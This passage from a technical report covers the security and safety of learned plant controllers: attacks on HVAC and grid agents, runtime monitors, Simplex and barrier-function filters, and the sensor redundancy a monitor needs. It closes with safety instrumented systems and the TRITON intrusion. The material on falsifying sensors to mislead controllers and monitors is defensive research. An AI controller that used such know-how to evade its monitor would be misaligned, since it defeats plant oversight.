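| Measure | PI, true readings | PI, attacked | MPC, true readings | MPC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated heat-pump life (years) | 15 | 15 | 15 | 13.2 |
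| Valve operations, centre room | 33 | 980 | 16 | 15 |
| Valve operations, south room | 218 | 144 | 85 | 82 |
| Mean squared temperature error, south room | 5.06 | 6.09 | 1.68 | 4.28 |

Under MPC, the attack increased the heat pump's energy use and raised the number of valve operations in the west room from 61 to 95, while the valves in the centre and south rooms moved about as often as before. Under PI, the attack did not affect the heat pump, but the valve in the centre room operated about 30 times as often. Ge and colleagues conclude that an attack is more likely to shorten the heat pump's life under MPC and to wear out valves under PI.

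MPC still controlled the temperature better. In all three rooms for which the study gives figures, its error under attack was smaller than the PI controller's error with true readings. An operator who cares mainly about comfort would therefore prefer MPC even during this attack.

The estimate of the heat pump's life needs more caution. Ge and colleagues derived it from energy use and say that three months of attack shortens the life from 15 years to 13.2. But energy use in the three listed rooms rose by 23%, so on this measure three months of attack would use up only about three extra weeks of the heat pump's life. A loss of almost two years makes sense only if the attack continues for as long as the heat pump lasts.

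The valve result may also have little to do with prediction. The MPC controller could change the valves only once every five minutes, and a minimum interval might have protected the PI controller's valves too. The attacker was trying to overwork the heat pump, so the PI controller's valve wear was a side effect. An attack aimed at the valves might produce a different result with both controllers.

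The study also did not involve a learned model. Its MPC controller used equations for the heat flow between rooms, floors and walls, so the results compare planning with simple feedback. They do show that a more capable controller can have a weakness that the older one lacks, and vice versa. The MPC controller also took in outdoor temperature, sunlight and heat from inside the building. Ge and colleagues did not alter those inputs, but an attacker could also falsify any of them.

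### Attacks that transfer between grid agents

*Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (Pan, Lee and colleagues, 2021) tests whether operators can protect a learned controller by keeping its details secret. The controllers tested are agents from Learning to Run a Power Network, a competition for software that operates a simulated grid. The agents prevent blackouts by changing how power lines connect at substations and adjusting generators.

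Pan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that disconnects power lines. Its reward was the negative of the agent's, so it learned which disconnections did the most harm. It could attack only about a sixth of the lines, at most once every 50 five-minute steps. They excluded lines whose loss would cause an immediate blackout.

One competition-winning agent kept the grid running for the full 864 steps, or three days, when it was not attacked. It lasted 104 steps on average when an attacker disconnected lines at random, and seven steps against an attacker trained by playing against it.

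The team then tested whether an attacker trained against one agent could defeat another. The table shows the average number of steps before a blackout. The KAIST and Nanyang agents came first and third in the same 2020 competition, and D3QN is a weaker baseline agent.

| Attacker trained against | KAIST agent | Nanyang agent | D3QN agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 790 | 451 | 128 |
| KAIST agent | 18 | 98 | 27 |
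| Nanyang agent | 118 | 186 | 27 |
| D3QN agent | 444 | 409 | 25 |

The attacker trained against the KAIST agent defeated the Nanyang agent sooner than the attacker trained against the Nanyang agent itself. It had apparently learned which lines were critical to the grid, and this helped it more than knowing one agent's peculiarities. Pan and colleagues conclude that hiding an agent's code or training method is not a sufficient defence.

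Secrecy may still have some value. The attacker trained against the weak D3QN agent did little harm to the Nanyang agent, so an attacker needs a good substitute to practise on. The attacker also needs an accurate simulation of the grid. Network diagrams and settings may therefore deserve more protection than the policy. CISA says such engineering data stays useful to attackers for a long time, and warns that collecting plant data in one place for AI makes it easier to plan a targeted attack.

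Transfer could also make attacks last longer. Langner notes that Iran changed the number of centrifuges in each group over time, and that this would have made Stuxnet's pressure attack useless. Retraining a grid agent might not stop an attack in the same way, if an attack that works on agents from different teams also works on the next version of the same agent.

The experiment does not show that learned agents are easier to defeat than conventional control, because Pan and colleagues did not test a conventional controller against the same attacks. The attacker disconnected lines in the simulated grid rather than deceiving the agent, and losing critical lines would endanger a grid under any controller. The KAIST agent did much better than the Nanyang agent without an attack but failed sooner against the strongest attacker, so normal performance was a poor guide to security.

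### New routes into the plant

The strongest argument that learned controllers make plants less secure is that they may give outsiders more access. CISA warns that AI can introduce attack paths that are remotely reachable and exposed to the internet. Some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. Vendors may also want to collect plant data for training, sometimes through cloud services or staff in other countries.

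CISA recommends sending data out of the control network to the AI system without giving that system lasting access to the network. This suits software that only advises operators, but a learned controller in the cloud has to send setpoints back, so the plant also needs an incoming connection. Running the policy on site would avoid that connection during operation, although the plant would still need a way to load new versions. CISA suggests that owners ask vendors whether a product can run on site without a continuous connection.

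However, many plants can already be attacked by easier means than deceiving a neural network. The attackers in the FBI's advisory needed an exposed PLC and ordinary programming software. Conventional attacks are also getting easier. MeriTalk's *Feds Warn of Active Cyber Threat Targeting Siemens Devices* reports on an August 2026 advisory about attackers who use AI tools to write scripts for breaking into Siemens PLCs. The US agencies that issued it say this reduces the skill and time required.

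Rewriting a PLC can also do more damage than misleading the learned policy above it, because an attacker who controls the PLC can delete its interlocks, while a misled policy is still limited by them. Misleading the policy is harder to detect, since the PLC program remains unchanged, the command comes from an authorised source, and the result may look like an ordinary bad decision. This attack would appeal most to someone who wants to raise costs or wear out equipment slowly, or who can reach the training data or forecasts but not the PLC.

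The confirmed attacks at Natanz and those described in the FBI's advisory were all on conventional PLCs. That doesn't establish that nobody has attacked a learned controller in a working plant, because far fewer plants have one and the victims of a subtle attack might not recognise it.

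## Runtime monitors and safety envelopes around a learned controller

Runtime assurance checks what a command would do to the plant, and overrides the learned controller before the plant leaves its safe states. It can therefore stop a harmful command from a misled or backdoored policy, which a check on the command's source would miss because the policy is authorised. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the learned controller's authority, because testing and verification before deployment cannot anticipate every situation. The safety envelope is the set of states and actions that hard-coded limits allow.

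### Clipping and interlocks

Clipping replaces any out-of-range command with the nearest permitted value. It needs no model of the plant. However, it limits only the command, and the plant's state also depends on the heat load, the weather and the equipment.

In a hypothetical server room with a 32 °C limit, the computers warm the air by up to 3 °C per step, and each unit of cooling removes 1 °C. The cooling runs from 0 to 4 units and can change by only one unit per step. A controller that keeps choosing 0 stays within that range but will eventually let the room exceed its temperature limit. Engineers could raise the minimum to 3 units, but the cooling would then waste energy whenever the computers were less busy.

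An interlock adds a condition on the plant's state, such as "above a certain temperature, ignore the learned controller and increase the cooling". Choosing that temperature is difficult. If the cooling is off when the interlock acts at 32 °C, it takes three steps to catch up, and the room can reach 35 °C. To be safe in every case, the interlock has to act at any temperature above 26 °C. At 27 °C, one more step without cooling could take the room to 30 °C, and it would then pass 32 °C however quickly the cooling increased.

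When no permitted action was safe, Luo and colleagues' chiller controller returned control to the plant's hand-written rules, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

### How early a monitor must act

Engineers can calculate the threshold from two numbers. If $r$ is the fastest possible temperature rise and $d$ is the time from detecting a problem to stopping the rise, the monitor must act at

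$$T_{\text{act}}=T_{\max}-r\,d$$

*Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Data Center Cooling Control* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) sets the limit at 32 °C, the maximum for a common class of servers. The rates and delays in the table are illustrative.

| Fastest rise | Time until the rise stops | Monitor must act at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 °C per minute | 3 minutes | 29.6 °C |
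| 0.8 °C per minute | 8 minutes | 25.6 °C |
| 4 °C per minute | 3 minutes | 20 °C |
| 4 °C per minute | 30 seconds | 30 °C |

At 0.8 °C per minute, the room can warm by 2.4 °C during a three-minute delay, so the monitor must act at 29.6 °C. If the monitor checks the temperature only every five minutes, the delay can grow to eight minutes and the threshold falls to 25.6 °C. A thermometer that may read 0.5 °C too low would also lower the threshold, from 29.6 °C to 29.1 °C for the three-minute delay.

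At 4 °C per minute, a three-minute delay puts the threshold at 20 °C. Wang and colleagues describe 21 °C as a typical setpoint, so the monitor would take over at normal temperatures and the learned controller might never run. Faster detection or faster cooling would solve this problem, but a better policy would not.

### The Simplex architecture

Seto and colleagues proposed the Simplex architecture in 1998 as a safe way to upgrade control systems while they were running. It combines an unverified controller that performs well, a simpler fallback controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches between them. With $\pi_L$ for the learned controller and $\pi_F$ for the fallback, the switching rule is

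$$a_t=\begin{cases}\pi_L(s_t) & \text{if } s_t\in\mathcal T\\[2pt] \pi_F(s_t) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\text{with}\quad \mathcal T\subseteq\mathcal R\subseteq\mathcal S$$

The safe set $\mathcal S$ contains every state within the plant's limits. The recoverable set $\mathcal R$ contains the states from which the fallback can still keep the plant safe. The monitor lets the learned controller run only while the plant's state is in the trigger set $\mathcal T$, which must be small enough that nothing the learned controller does before the fallback takes over can move the plant out of $\mathcal R$.

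Suppose the three minutes in the first row of the table consist of one minute for the handover and two for the extra cooling to take effect. The safe set then extends to 32 °C, the recoverable set to 30.4 °C and the trigger set to 29.6 °C. A room at 31 °C is still within its limit, but it can reach 32.6 °C even if the fallback takes over immediately. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, calls confusing the safe set with the recoverable set a common error.

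Al-Eryani also requires the fallback to have more control authority than the learned controller, since it may have to undo that controller's actions. In a cooling plant, this could mean keeping some fan or chiller capacity in reserve. A chiller's minimum rest time between starts can delay a fallback that needs that chiller.

Simplex requires engineers to verify only the fallback and the switching rule. They do not need to understand the neural network, and they can retrain it every day without invalidating the verification. If the plant changes, they have to repeat the verification.

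### Shields and barrier functions

Simplex replaces the learned controller altogether, which is often more than the situation requires. A shield blocks only the unsafe actions and lets the learned controller choose among the rest. Engineers calculate in advance which states are recoverable by working backwards from the limit and assuming the worst disturbances. In the invented server room, whether a state is recoverable depends on how much cooling is already running.

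| Cooling now running | Highest recoverable temperature |
|---|---|
| 0 units | 29 °C |
| 1 unit | 31 °C |
| 2 or more units | 32 °C |

Suppose the room is at 29 °C with one unit of cooling and the learned controller commands none. The next temperature could be 32 °C, still within the limit, so a check of the next temperature alone would allow the command. The shield blocks it because 32 °C with no cooling is not recoverable. It allows one unit, which leads to at most 31 °C, or two units, which lead to at most 30 °C.

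The shield also allows higher temperatures than the interlock, which had to act whenever the temperature exceeded 26 °C because it did not account for how much cooling was running. But a complete table is practical only for a few variables, since the number of combinations grows very quickly with each added variable.

A control barrier function replaces the table with a formula. Engineers choose a function $h$ that is zero or positive in the states they want to allow and negative elsewhere. Every action must then satisfy

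$$h(s_{t+1})\ \ge\ (1-\gamma)\,h(s_t),\qquad 0<\gamma\le 1$$

Here $\gamma$ sets how quickly the plant may approach the boundary and is not the discount factor from reinforcement learning. If the plant starts with $h\ge 0$ and every step satisfies the condition, $h$ never becomes negative. With $h=32-T$ and $\gamma=0.25$, a room at 28 °C may warm to at most 29 °C in one step, and a room at 31 °C to at most 31.25 °C.

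The condition is useful only if the controller always has an available action that satisfies it. In the invented room, $h=32-T$ doesn't guarantee this, because at 32 °C with no cooling, every action leads to a violation if the computers are busy. A better choice for $h$ is the highest recoverable temperature, from the table above, minus the current temperature. At 29 °C with one unit of cooling, $h$ is 2. Zero units could bring $h$ to −3, one unit to 0 and two units to 2. With $\gamma=1$ the controller may choose one or two units, but with $\gamma=0.5$ it must choose two.

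A safety filter uses such a condition to correct a command while changing it as little as possible:

$$a_t=\arg\min_{a}\ \lVert a-\pi_L(s_t)\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad h\big(f(s_t,a)\big)\ge(1-\gamma)\,h(s_t)$$

The plant model $f$ predicts the next state, and the filter passes safe commands through unchanged. Developers can also use the filter during training, as in *CBF-RL* (2025).

### Predictive safety filters

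Finding a good barrier function for a whole plant is difficult. A predictive safety filter avoids part of this work by searching for a backup plan at every step. It accepts the learned controller's command only if it can find a sequence of later actions that stays within every limit and ends in a state known to be safe. Otherwise, it makes the smallest change to the command that allows such a plan. If it finds no plan at the next step, it follows the rest of the previous one.

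In the hypothetical room at 29 °C, the filter would change the request from no cooling to one unit, and plan two and then three units afterwards. Even with the computers at full load, the temperature would rise to 31 °C, then 32 °C, and stay there.

This resembles model predictive control, but the filter minimises the change to the learned controller's command instead of the cost of running the plant. It can handle several limits and slow equipment at once. However, it must solve an optimisation problem within every control interval, and its guarantee holds only if the model and the assumed disturbances are right.

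### Tests on data center cooling

Wang and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison for data centers, using their controller, Safari. It sets the temperature and flow of the air supplied to a server hall every 15 minutes. The policy first learns to imitate a conventional controller from past records, then continues learning while it runs the plant. A filter predicts the hall's temperature at the end of each interval and, if the prediction exceeds 32 °C, makes the smallest change to the action that lowers the predicted temperature to 32 °C. The filter therefore enforces the barrier condition with $h=32-T$ and $\gamma=1$, the least strict form of that condition.

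Wang and colleagues tested three versions in the EnergyPlus building simulator. Safari-1 assumes that temperatures settle within each interval, Safari-2 models how they change during the interval, and Safari-3 also assumes the fastest rise in computing power in past records. The table covers 50 simulated days of learning, and its approximate counts are calculated from the study's ratios. Three-quarters of the violations exceeded the limit by less than the amount in the last column.

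| Method | Violations of the 32 °C limit | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward only | 500 | 14.5 °C |
| Simplex, switching after a violation | 360 | 7.6 °C |
| Filter with a linear model | 500 | 2.3 °C |
| Safari-1 | 450 | 1.5 °C |
| Safari-2 | 5 | 0.8 °C |

The poor result for Simplex is weak evidence of how it would perform with a proper margin. In this test, the monitor switched to maximum cooling only after it had observed an unsafe temperature, so the switching threshold had no margin below the safety limit. With a 15-minute control interval, the monitor was bound to act too late.

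In a harder test, computing power varied within each interval, following records from a data center with 4,000 servers. The unfiltered policy used 79.5 kW on average and broke the limit 3,446 times. Safari-3 used 82.2 kW and broke it 18 times. The filter therefore removed more than 99% of the violations and raised power use by about 3%. Safari-3 still used 26% less power than the conventional controller, which used 110.7 kW.

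That saving is probably larger than a real plant would achieve, because the conventional controller held a fixed temperature without optimizing energy use. Luo and colleagues saved 9–13% against well-tuned rules in real buildings. The comparison with the unfiltered policy is more useful for judging the filter, because both policies ran in the same simulator.

Safari-1 to Safari-3 treat the air in a hall as evenly mixed, so they could miss a hot spot. *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) added a version that predicts temperatures throughout the hall, using a simplified model built from detailed airflow simulations. In a simulated hall with 299 servers, this version used about 14% less power than a PID controller, and the more accurate of its two variants almost always stayed within the temperature limit. An unfiltered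 policy saved 15.2% but broke the limit many times.

Later work develops the same idea. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a method that checks whether temperatures are acceptable at each rack instead of assuming a uniform temperature. *A Safety-Aware Direct Control Optimization Method for Industrial Data Center Cooling Systems* (2026) combines range limits, rate limits and a limit on supply-air temperature in a controller that sets fan and compressor speeds directly. The paper, which has not been peer reviewed, reports that power usage effectiveness (PUE) improved by up to 11.7%, based on a data center's operating data.

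*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) warns that a filter that moves every unsafe command to the nearest permitted one can make a policy perform worse. It recommends adding a test of each policy in a detailed simulation of the data center before deployment. That test could miss a backdoor, so the working plant would still need the filter.

### When the plant model is wrong

A filter can approve dangerous actions if its model of the plant is wrong. Suppose new computers in the invented room raise the maximum heat gain from 3 °C to 4 °C per step, but nobody updates the shield. At 29 °C with one unit of cooling, the shield still allows the controller to keep cooling at one unit, and the room can reach 35 °C before the cooling stops the rise.

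A physics-based model reduces this risk. Wang and colleagues compared their thermal model, used in Safari-2, with a neural network that predicted temperatures. The network predicted unsafe conditions poorly when trained only on data from past safe operation. Its average error fell below 0.5 °C only when the training data included random actions that had made the hall unsafe. The thermal model had an average error below 0.9 °C using safe data alone, because conservation of energy also applies at temperatures the hall has never reached.

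Individual errors can exceed the 0.9 °C average, so the filter needs a margin below the real limit. Plants also change over time. *Phyllis* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2023) addresses how to adapt a learned controller quickly to changes in a data center while keeping temperatures safe. But if the filter's own model also updates automatically, poisoned data could weaken both it and the policy, so engineers should approve changes to that model separately.

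An interlock based on measured temperature does not use the filter's model while running, so it can catch some of the filter's mistakes if its threshold leaves enough time. Wang and colleagues say that random changes in heat load make it hard to guarantee that a filter will eliminate violations. They suggest, but did not test, a backup that checks the temperature about once a second and sends cold air from a standby cooling unit to the hot area when the temperature nears the limit.

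### Conservatism and frequent switching

Large safety margins can cancel the savings that justified the learned controller. Using a single worst case for all conditions is part of the problem. Safari-3 instead looks up the fastest past rise in computing power from the current level, so it can use a smaller margin when a large rise is unlikely. But a new kind of computing job could cause a faster rise than any in the records.

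A more accurate calculation of the recoverable set also helps. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out that a cautious estimate of this set makes Simplex intervene more often than necessary. Their method does most of the analysis in advance, then calculates the set for current conditions during operation, and it can choose among several fallback controllers. In path-tracking tests for mobile robots, it kept the system safe when the team introduced faults. Engineers would have to repeat the analysis for a cooling plant because its dynamics are different.

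Repeated switching between controllers can also wear out equipment. If a monitor uses a single threshold of 29.6 °C, the fallback could take control, cool the room slightly, hand control back, and repeat this every few minutes. Engineers can prevent this by using different thresholds for leaving and resuming learned control. For example, the fallback could take over at 29.6 °C and keep control until the room has stayed below 28 °C for ten minutes. The delay should apply only to resuming learned control, since delaying the fallback would reduce the safety margin.

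Filters can also make commands jump back and forth, which Jäger and colleagues call chattering. Including rate limits in the filter's calculation can reduce chattering. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier design, Neural Simplex, in which the safety controller sends limited information to the learned one to avoid unnecessary takeovers. This connection should not let the learned controller influence the monitor.

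### Monitors with attacked sensors

All these protections depend on knowing the plant's state, so false readings that cause errors in the policy can cause errors in the monitor too. *Synergistic Simplex* notes that running several copies of one system does not protect against a design fault that all the copies share, and that using different algorithms or kinds of sensors reduces such shared failures.

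Al-Eryani's October 2026 paper works out exactly how much sensor redundancy a monitor needs. The setting is a radio network where a learned controller balances load between cells and some of the monitor's measurements come from users' phones. In the paper's threat model, an attacker can falsify up to $q$ measurement channels by any amount and can also influence the learned controller.

The main result assumes a linear plant model, noise-free measurements and an immediate switch to the fallback. It concerns monitors that interrupt the learned controller only after the plant has left the trigger set. Such a monitor guarantees safety if and only if the safety-relevant output can still be recovered after removing any $2q$ channels. In symbols, every set $\Gamma$ of $2q$ channels must satisfy

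$$\mathcal N(A,C_{\Gamma^c})\subseteq\ker H$$

Here $A$ describes how the plant changes, $C_{\Gamma^c}$ describes what the remaining sensors measure, and $H$ selects the quantities that matter for safety. The left side contains all changes in the plant's state that the remaining sensors cannot detect, and the condition requires that none of them affect safety. The "only if" part also assumes that the learned controller can drive the plant into the undetected unsafe state, which may not be possible with few actuators.

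Three thermometers in the same well-mixed air show why the number is $2q$. If one gives a false reading, the other two agree and the monitor can ignore the false one. Removing any two leaves one, so the condition holds for $q=1$. With only two, a disagreement doesn't show which reading is false.

A monitor only has to estimate the parts of the plant's state that matter for safety, which can let it tolerate more corrupted channels. In Al-Eryani's six-cell test network, it could tolerate one corrupted channel if every cell's load mattered, two if only the load of one cell or of two cells on opposite sides of the network mattered, and three if only the total load mattered. Narrowing the safety condition to three cells made no difference. In a data center, the equivalent might be to monitor the air entering the servers without reconstructing the state of every pump and chiller.

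Trusted sensors can make a much larger difference. If the sensors an attacker cannot influence are enough to determine the safety-relevant output, the monitor can ignore all the others, however many are false. In the test network, two trusted counters were not enough, and the monitor could tolerate only one corrupted channel. With three, it could tolerate false data on all six untrusted channels. Two adjacent counters worked better than two placed far apart, but Al-Eryani warns that this depends on the network, so designers should calculate the placement instead of relying on intuition.

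A cooling plant's monitor should have its own protected sensors for the temperatures that must stay within limits, connected by a route that the learned controller and its suppliers cannot access. Authenticating messages from ordinary sensors is not enough, because a signed message can still contain a false reading. Certified shutdown systems also keep their logic and actuators separate.

A plant without enough trusted sensors can use a more cautious monitor. This monitor checks every state that fits the readings, allowing for up to $q$ false channels, and switches to the fallback if any lies outside the trigger set. With noise-free readings it stays safe even when the $2q$ condition fails, but the learned controller may get little time in control. An attacker who can push the plant close to the trigger boundary can also force a switch at will. The attack then reduces efficiency but not safety,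 provided the fallback can run the plant for long periods.

The result is mathematical, and its author tested it only on simulated networks. It assumes that the attacker always falsifies the same channels. Noise in real measurements makes an exact guarantee harder, and a model fitted to data can overstate the number of tolerable false channels. In one test, a model error of about 0.14% raised the calculated number from one to three, although the true number was still one. Designers can avoid this mistake by requiring unsafe changes to produce a clear sensor response, rather than one that is detectable only in theory.

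Even with perfect sensors, a system is unsafe if its fallback is too weak. Al-Eryani also simulated an attacker who created real extra load without falsifying anything. The monitor switched correctly every time, and the fallback kept the network safe with two extra sessions per period but not with five. Similarly, a data center customer could create extra heat by running demanding jobs on rented servers. The monitor would detect the rise in temperature, but only sufficient cooling capacity or a limit on computing power could stop the rise.

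## Independent safety instrumented systems

A safety instrumented system (SIS) has its own sensors, logic and final elements (the valves or breakers that stop the process), whereas a runtime monitor often shares sensors, valves and a network with the controller it checks. The only task of an SIS is to bring the plant to a safe state when a reading crosses a fixed threshold, for example by closing the fuel valve when a furnace gets too hot. It doesn't correct the learned controller's commands or try to keep the plant running.

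An SIS also has a stated probability of failure, whereas the results for a filter such as Safari-3 describe only one set of simulations. Engineers set a maximum probability of failure for each safety function before they build the SIS, then test and maintain the equipment to stay within that limit.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the two main standards for safety instrumented systems (SIS). According to Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, manufacturers use IEC 61508 to develop and certify safety equipment, and owners of process plants use IEC 61511 to combine that equipment into working systems. The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, does not permit AI inside a safety function, so a learned controller has to stay outside the SIS.

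### Safety integrity levels

Each safety function, such as closing a fuel valve, gets a safety integrity level (SIL). A demand is an event that requires the function to act.

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
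| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) suits functions that rarely have to act, and the hourly failure rate suits those that act often or continuously. A higher safety integrity level (SIL) also brings stricter rules for hardware, software and procedures, because the calculated probability leaves out some failures, such as those caused by design mistakes. Some industries consider SIL 4 unrealistic, although many railway signalling functions meet it.

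### A layer-of-protection calculation

A process plant normally has several layers of protection. The control system keeps the process in its normal range, and alarms prompt operators to step in if it doesn't. Behind them are the SIS and mechanical devices such as relief valves. Layer-of-protection analysis multiplies the frequency of an initiating event by the probability that each layer fails:

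$$f_{\text{hazard}}=f_{\text{demand}}\times \text{PFD}_1\times \text{PFD}_2\times\dots$$

Suppose control failures require a safety function to act 0.1 times a year, and the function's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.005. The hazard then occurs 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 times a year, or once in 2,000 years, which meets a target of 0.001 times a year. If a learned controller raises the demand rate to once a year, the hazard occurs 0.005 times a year, five times the target. The PFD must then fall to 0.001 to meet the target.

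These rates are invented, and published demand rates for plants with learned controllers are hard to find. A controller that saves energy by running closer to a limit would probably cause more demands, but one that keeps temperatures steadier, as Phaidra reports its coolant controller does, could cause fewer.

More frequent testing is one way to improve the function. For a simple function without redundancy, the PFD is roughly $\lambda\tau/2$, where $\lambda$ is the rate of dangerous failures that only a test or a demand reveals, and $\tau$ is the time between tests. If yearly tests give a PFD of 0.005, then $\lambda$ is 0.01 per year, and testing about every ten weeks lowers the PFD to 0.001. But that value is exactly on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. Lundteigen picks the stricter level in such cases, and SIL 3 requires hardware that still works after one device has failed.

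Owners can also add a protection layer. In Lundteigen's example, a tank with its existing layers was expected to have one dangerous overpressure every 833 years on average, while the target was one every 10,000 years. Adding a safety function that fails one time in 20 reduced the expected frequency to one every 16,667 years.

### How much credit the control system gets

The standards limit how reliable an owner can claim an ordinary control system is. The first edition of IEC 61511, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2003), does not allow analysts to assume that a control system causes dangerous failures less often than $10^{-5}$ per hour unless the system conforms to the standard. That is about 0.09 per year, close to the 0.1 in the example. The same limit would apply to a learned controller that had operated well for several years.

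A control system can also count as a protection layer, for example if it closes a second valve when the first one sticks. Derbyshire (2016), in *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2*, says an owner may claim a risk reduction of at most 10 for such a layer. The owner may claim one control-system layer if the control system started the event, and two if it didn't. The layers must be independent of whatever started the event. Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017) gives a hot backup controller as an example that doesn't qualify, because a common cause could disable both controllers.

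Under these rules, a runtime monitor on the same computer as the learned controller would probably receive no credit. A separate monitor with its own sensors could be credited with reducing risk by a factor of 10, which would bring the hazard frequency in the example back to 1 × 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 a year. Lundteigen's version of the method is stricter and gives the control system no credit for events that it started.

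Primatech notes that owners must also have procedures to identify changes that affect the SIS, including a redesign of the control system. Installing a learned controller would presumably count. After installation, the owner can compare the number of demands on the SIS with the assumed rate. If the true rate is 0.1 demands a year, the chance of two or more in the first six months is about 0.1%, so two demands would be strong evidence that an assumed rate of 0.1 is wrong. Six months without a demand would be weak evidence that it is right, because this would happen about 61% of the time even at one demand a year.

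### When demands become frequent

IEC 61511 classes a function as low-demand if it has to act no more than once a year, and as high-demand above that. At SIL 2, only a high-demand function needs hardware that tolerates one fault. In *How to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs) classified as high-demand mode*, Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025) calculated how many tests a year a function would need if it opens the outlet of a gas flare system and has a mechanical device as backup. The table shows their results.

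| Demands per year | Required PFD, target of 1 event in 10,000 years | Tests per year | Tests per year, target ten times stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 | 3.6 | 36 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 9 | 90 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 18 | 180 |
| 20 | 0.0005 | 36 | 359 |

Lundteigen and colleagues consider the most frequent testing unrealistic, partly because tests wear out the equipment. They suggest counting each successful response to a demand as part of the testing.

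For high-demand functions, the standard also lets owners use the hourly rate of dangerous failures. Analog Devices, a maker of electronic components, points out that the hazard can't occur more often than the safety function fails undetected, so this figure doesn't depend on the number of demands. In the earlier example, the function fails 0.01 times a year, so even under constant demand the hazard could occur at most 0.01 times a year, which is still ten times the target. The standard does not explain how to choose between the two measures, although the choice can change the SIL that a function needs.

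A safety function can also work in continuous mode, where it keeps the plant safe as part of normal operation. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* gives burner control in furnaces as an example. A safety filter that continuously corrects a learned controller's commands would arguably operate in this mode if no later safeguard could prevent the hazard. Even SIL 1 would then require a rate below one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

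### Testing independence

Multiplying probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the learned controller and the SIS share a temperature sensor, and one control failure in a hundred starts with a false reading from it. In those cases, the SIS receives the same false reading and doesn't act. The hazard then occurs

$$0.1\times(0.01\times 1+0.99\times 0.005)\approx 0.0015$$

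times a year, three times the original figure and above the target. If one failure in ten started this way, the result would be about 0.01, or 20 times the original figure. The 2003 edition allows the control system to use SIS devices only if a control failure can't compromise the safety function. Learned controllers often use dozens of readings, so engineers may be tempted to include those from the SIS. A separate sensor avoids the problem unless the same dirt or calibration mistake affects both.

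Networks and engineering workstations can also connect the two systems. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017) describes fully air-gapped designs as a legacy concept. Integrated designs keep the safety logic separate but put it on a common network, sometimes with one workstation to program both systems. A few designs run control and safety in the same controller. The association warns that cyber risk grows with integration. Access protection on a shared workstation can prevent an engineer from changing the SIS by accident, but an attacker who takes over the workstation may be able to change both systems.

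Using two suppliers is not automatically safer than using one. The 61508 Association says separate design teams give some implicit assurance against common faults, while suppliers of integrated systems address these faults explicitly by using different hardware and software, and independent certifiers check the result. Separation also helps when a learned controller is retrained often, because the owner can change the control system without touching the SIS.

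Control and protection can also fail together because they depend on the same person. The UK's workplace safety regulator warns that operators often perform both control and risk-reduction tasks, and may rely on the control system's own sensor to notice a problem (HSE, 2016). An operator who supervises a learned controller from its display is therefore not an independent layer of protection.

Shared design assumptions are harder to find, because the equipment may be completely separate. Suppose engineers chose a trip temperature for a plant that always ran two pumps, so that losing one left half the flow. If a learned controller saves energy by running one pump, losing it stops the flow entirely and the temperature rises faster. The SIS still trips at the same temperature, but that is now too late. IEC 61511 calls the time from a failure to the hazardous event the process safety time, and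 the safety function must complete its action within that time. Engineers should recalculate it for every operating pattern that the learned controller can choose.

### The TRITON intrusion

A calculated PFD does not account for an attacker who first disables the safety function. In 2017, malware known as TRITON or TRISIS became the first to target an SIS directly. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that the attacker gained remote access to the SIS engineering workstation and tried to reprogram the Schneider Electric Triconex safety controllers. Some controllers detected a problem with their program code, entered a failed-safe state and shut the plant down.

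Miller, Brubaker and colleagues (2019), in *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping*, describe the shutdown as inadvertent. The controllers' internal checks worked, but the attacker had already reached the computer that could change the safety logic. Dragos, a security company that found the malware at a victim in the Middle East, reports in *TRISIS Malware* (2017) that the malware did not rely on an inherent vulnerability in the product. The company also considered the malware too narrowly targeted to be an immediate threat to other plants.

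The same group later broke into another critical facility. According to Trend Micro's *New Critical Infrastructure Facility Hit by Group Behind TRITON*, the attackers were in that facility's networks for almost a year before they reached the SIS workstation, so defenders had a long time to find them.

None of these reports involved a learned controller, but one could make a disabled SIS more dangerous. An attacker who has silently disabled a safety function still needs a demand on that function to cause harm. The average wait is ten years at 0.1 demands a year and one year at one demand a year. An attacker who can also mislead the learned controller may be able to create a demand instead of waiting for one.

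After the 2017 attack, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised owners to remove and secure the key that puts a Triconex controller into programming mode, and to display an alarm whenever the controller is in that mode. It also advised them to clean laptops from other networks before connecting them to the safety network. The second edition of IEC 61511 requires a security risk assessment of the safety instrumented system, but Derbyshire criticises it for not specifying what owners must do in the stages after they identify the threats.

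### Grids and data centers without a formal SIS

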